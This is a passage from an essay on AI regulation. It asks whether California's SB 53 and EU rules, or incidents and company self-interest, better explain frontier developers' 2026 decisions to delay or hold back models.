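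Still, laws on catastrophic risk are unlikely to have an effect on this scale. The GDPR covers small developers as well as large ones, and an app that earns very little may not be worth the cost of compliance. The duties on frontier models apply to a handful of companies that spend billions of dollars and cannot easily leave the California or EU market. A small company might similarly stay below a compute threshold because it cannot afford the duties above it, but training at that scale is so expensive that few such companies exist.

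### A legal floor, or incidents and self-interest?

One reading of the 2026 cases is that the laws set a minimum level of restraint for developers. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes a version of this argument in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, describing the state laws as steps towards "a common baseline". A company that has published a framework under SB 53 cannot simply ignore it when a release becomes urgent, and in the EU the company could lose access to the market. On this view, OpenAI's managers did not need to mention the law in August because releasing Astra without safeguards was no longer a serious option.

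Companies have left themselves room to be less careful. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Fortune reports. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while careless ones continued, the world might be less safe. A legal minimum would be most useful if competition led a company to use a clause like OpenAI's. But SB 53, which was already in force, did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise.

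The other reading is that developers held back because of incidents and their own interests. They had done so before the laws applied. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a publicly downloadable model for the second time that summer to run more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Several companies added safeguards against biological weapons that year.

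The order of events in 2026 also fits this reading better. OpenAI paused training and expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion, and only then asked California to require monitoring.

Incidents and self-interest therefore explain the three decisions to hold back models better than the laws do. The laws have more clearly affected smaller matters, such as which risks testers examine. They could still set a minimum standard that has not yet been needed, but there is no known case in which a developer's published framework or the AI Office stopped it from releasing a model it wanted to release.
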